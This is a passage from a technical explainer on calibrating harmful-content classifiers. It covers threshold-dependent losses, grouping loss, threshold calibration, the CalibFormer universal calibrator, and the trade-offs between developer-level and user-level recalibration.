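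The ECE doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is a poor guide to the gain from recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The gain was almost unrelated to the ECE but closely followed an estimate based on the formula.

### Cases that share a score but not a probability

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 200 messages a score of 0.5. Half come from a general chat, and each has a 0.95 probability of being harmful. The other half come from a nurses' forum like the one in the previous section, and each has a 0.05 probability of being harmful. The score equals the average probability across the 200 messages, but it is off by 0.45 for each message.

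| | Cost using the score | Cost with a separate probability for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking team, threshold 0.9 | 100 | 50 |
| Review team, threshold 0.1 | 100 | 50 |

The blocking team leaves up all 200 messages and misses 100 harmful ones. If it could tell the groups apart, it would block the chat messages, with a loss of 45 for five wrong removals, and miss only the five harmful messages from nurses. The review team reads all 200 messages, including 95 harmless ones from nurses that it could have skipped if it could tell the groups apart. No map from scores to probabilities can help either team, because every message has the same score.

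This defect is called grouping loss. Under the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that the model scores the same. The refinement part of the Brier score for these messages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Grouping loss accounts for 0.2025 of that, and a better model could remove it. The remaining 0.0475 comes from chance in the outcomes.

A user's loss from this depends on the threshold. If the groups' true probabilities were 0.4 and 0.6, neither team would lose anything, because each team should make the same decision for both groups. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that grouping loss matters most when the calibrated score is close to the threshold. If the score is exactly at the threshold and the true probabilities behind it differ, the user always loses something.

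In the hate-speech tests, isotonic regression improved decisions more than any other method that used only the score, including two newer and more complicated ones. Methods that also used the text improved decisions even more. These included fine-tuning the model's last layer and stacking, which trains a second model on both the text features and the first model's score. One form of stacking took about ten million times as long to run as isotonic regression.

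An option that needs fewer resources is to divide the cases into regions with similar features and recalibrate within each region. In the example, this would give the nurses' messages 0.05 and the chat messages 0.95. This method is a form of multicalibration and needs enough labels in every region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that it gained less than fine-tuning or stacking.

### Predicting the cost of a decision in advance

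A user may also want to predict a decision rule's average loss before adopting it. For a yes-or-no outcome, a calibrated score is enough to do this. The prediction is harder when the outcome is a quantity, such as the length of a hospital stay, and the forecast is a probability distribution.

The usual standard for such forecasts is average calibration, which requires half of all outcomes to fall below the forecast median, 90% below the forecast 90th percentile, and so on. Suppose patients with short forecasts stay longer than their forecast median 70% of the time, and an equal number with long forecasts do so 30% of the time. The overall rate is 50%, so the forecasts meet the standard at the median, but a hospital that books a new patient whenever a current one has a short forecast will be overbooked more often than it expects.

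*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter condition. The hospital might book a new patient if the forecast gives the current one at least an 80% chance of leaving within three days. Threshold calibration requires average calibration among the patients who meet this rule and, separately, among those who don't. It requires the same for every other number of days and percentage. Sahoo and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the forecasts correctly predict the average loss of every such rule, however serious each of the two errors is.

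The algorithm finds the rule with the largest calibration error, splits the cases by that rule and applies isotonic regression to each side. It repeats these steps until no rule has an error above the allowed limit, ε. The number of rounds is at most proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that the algorithm can measure the errors exactly, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new cases when data are limited.

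Threshold calibration was tested on two practical problems and on standard benchmarks. In one problem, a hospital uses forecasts of patients' length of stay to schedule elective procedures. In the other, an agency uses satellite images to forecast wealth and sends aid to regions below a cut-off. For each dataset, the tests simulated 2,500 users with different cut-offs and costs. Threshold calibration reduced the gap between predicted and actual losses more than the alternatives, while average calibration sometimes left the gap unchanged or widened it.

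The users' actual losses stayed about the same or fell slightly. The guarantee covers only the prediction of losses, so losses need not fall. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a forecaster who gives every patient the hospital's overall distribution of lengths of stay, much like the constant forecast in the first section, is already threshold-calibrated but of little use.

### A calibrator for models it has never seen

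All these methods need labelled cases for each model and task. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) presents CalibFormer, a single calibrator meant to work on new models and tasks without further training.

CalibFormer, a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters, estimates the chance that a language model has classified a new text correctly after reading a few labelled examples in its prompt. The language model predicts the label of each example from the ones before it, so the examples also serve as a tiny test set. CalibFormer bases its estimate on the two highest probabilities at each step and on measures of how accurate the previous prediction was.

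Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other datasets. These datasets include WikiToxic, which contains toxic comments, and WildGuard, which contains harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives the ECE with randomly chosen examples. The middle column is the ECE after fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt.

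| Language model and data | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, WikiToxic | 19.9% | 12.6% | 9.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, WildGuard | 46.5% | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WikiToxic | 10.4% | 7.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WildGuard | 16.3% | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, WikiToxic | 15.2% | 6.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, WildGuard | 25.3% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

Across all eight datasets, CalibFormer reduced Phi-4-mini's average error from 25.7% to 7.2%, compared with 9.1% for temperature scaling. Dhar and colleagues also tested CalibFormer with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four datasets without toxicity data, where the average error fell from 12.2% to 4.5%. In a separate comparison, isotonic regression had an error of 11.1%, compared with 5.4% for CalibFormer. They attribute isotonic regression's higher error to its need for more data.

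The training tasks included toxicity detection, so the toxicity results show transfer to new data and models, but not to a new kind of task. CalibFormer can also make a well-calibrated model slightly worse. On one set of product reviews, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's error from 4.9% to 5.4%. The remaining errors of 3% to 9% are large for a user with a threshold of 0.99. The ECE here measures confidence in the chosen label, so it can miss errors at a particular threshold, as the previous section explained.

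### Recalibrating once or for each user

A developer can recalibrate a model once and give everyone the same probabilities, or each user can fit a map to its own labelled cases. The developer can usually collect far more labels, enough for isotonic regression or for separate maps in different regions. But its map is right only for the population and the policy behind those labels. A user's own map reflects that user's messages and rules, though a user with few labels may be able to fit only one or two parameters. About 100 labels were enough for a two-parameter correction in the fixed-data tests of reward models and judges described earlier.

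The two arrangements work well together if only the base rate differs between the developer's data and the user's. Sun and colleagues analyse a method in which the developer first recalibrates on plentiful data, and the user then labels a small sample to correct for its own base rate. To keep the squared error of the probabilities below ε, the user needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. If the user instead fits a map from scratch, by sorting scores into bins and using the frequency in each, it needs a number proportional to 1/ε^1.5. For ε = 0.001, a typical error of about 0.03 in the probability, the combined method needs 1,000 labels instead of about 32,000, ignoring constant factors.

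If the policy or the style of the messages differs too, the user needs its own labels to learn how scores relate to outcomes on its messages. These labels may be scarce because harmful messages are rare, because experts have to judge them or because privacy rules prevent people from reading them. Users often turn to someone else's classifier because they lack the labels to train their own.

A user with a small labelling budget can learn more by using the scores to choose which messages to label. The frequency of harm at a given score doesn't depend on how many of those messages someone labels, so the blocking team could label only messages that score near 0.95. If 96 out of 100 are harmful, the true frequency is probably between 90% and 99%, and the team can block such messages with some confidence. A random sample of 100 messages from a platform where 1% are harmful would contain about one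 harmful message.

Both arrangements assume that later cases resemble the ones used in the fit. Guo and colleagues state this assumption. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the data changed.

An update to the model can also make the map wrong, even if the messages stay the same. Suppose the developer releases a new version whose sigmoid probabilities are already calibrated, and a user keeps applying the Platt correction from the start of this section. A raw score of 3 now corresponds to a true probability of 0.95, but the old map still converts it to 0.61. The blocking team would remove only messages with a true probability above 0.992. The corrected scores would look like plausible probabilities, so the team might not notice the error until it labelled new messages.

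A developer who recalibrates for everyone can avoid this mismatch by releasing each new model with a new map. Users with their own maps have to refit them after every update, or keep using the old version of the model for as long as the developer offers it. They also need to know when the developer's map changes, because a correction fitted to the developer's probabilities becomes outdated even if the model is the same.

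The developer's choice of map can limit later uses of the predictor. If isotonic regression merges all raw scores from 3 to 5 into a probability of 0.9, a user whose messages differ within that range can no longer separate them. Publishing the raw score alongside the probability avoids this and lets users with enough labels fit their own map.
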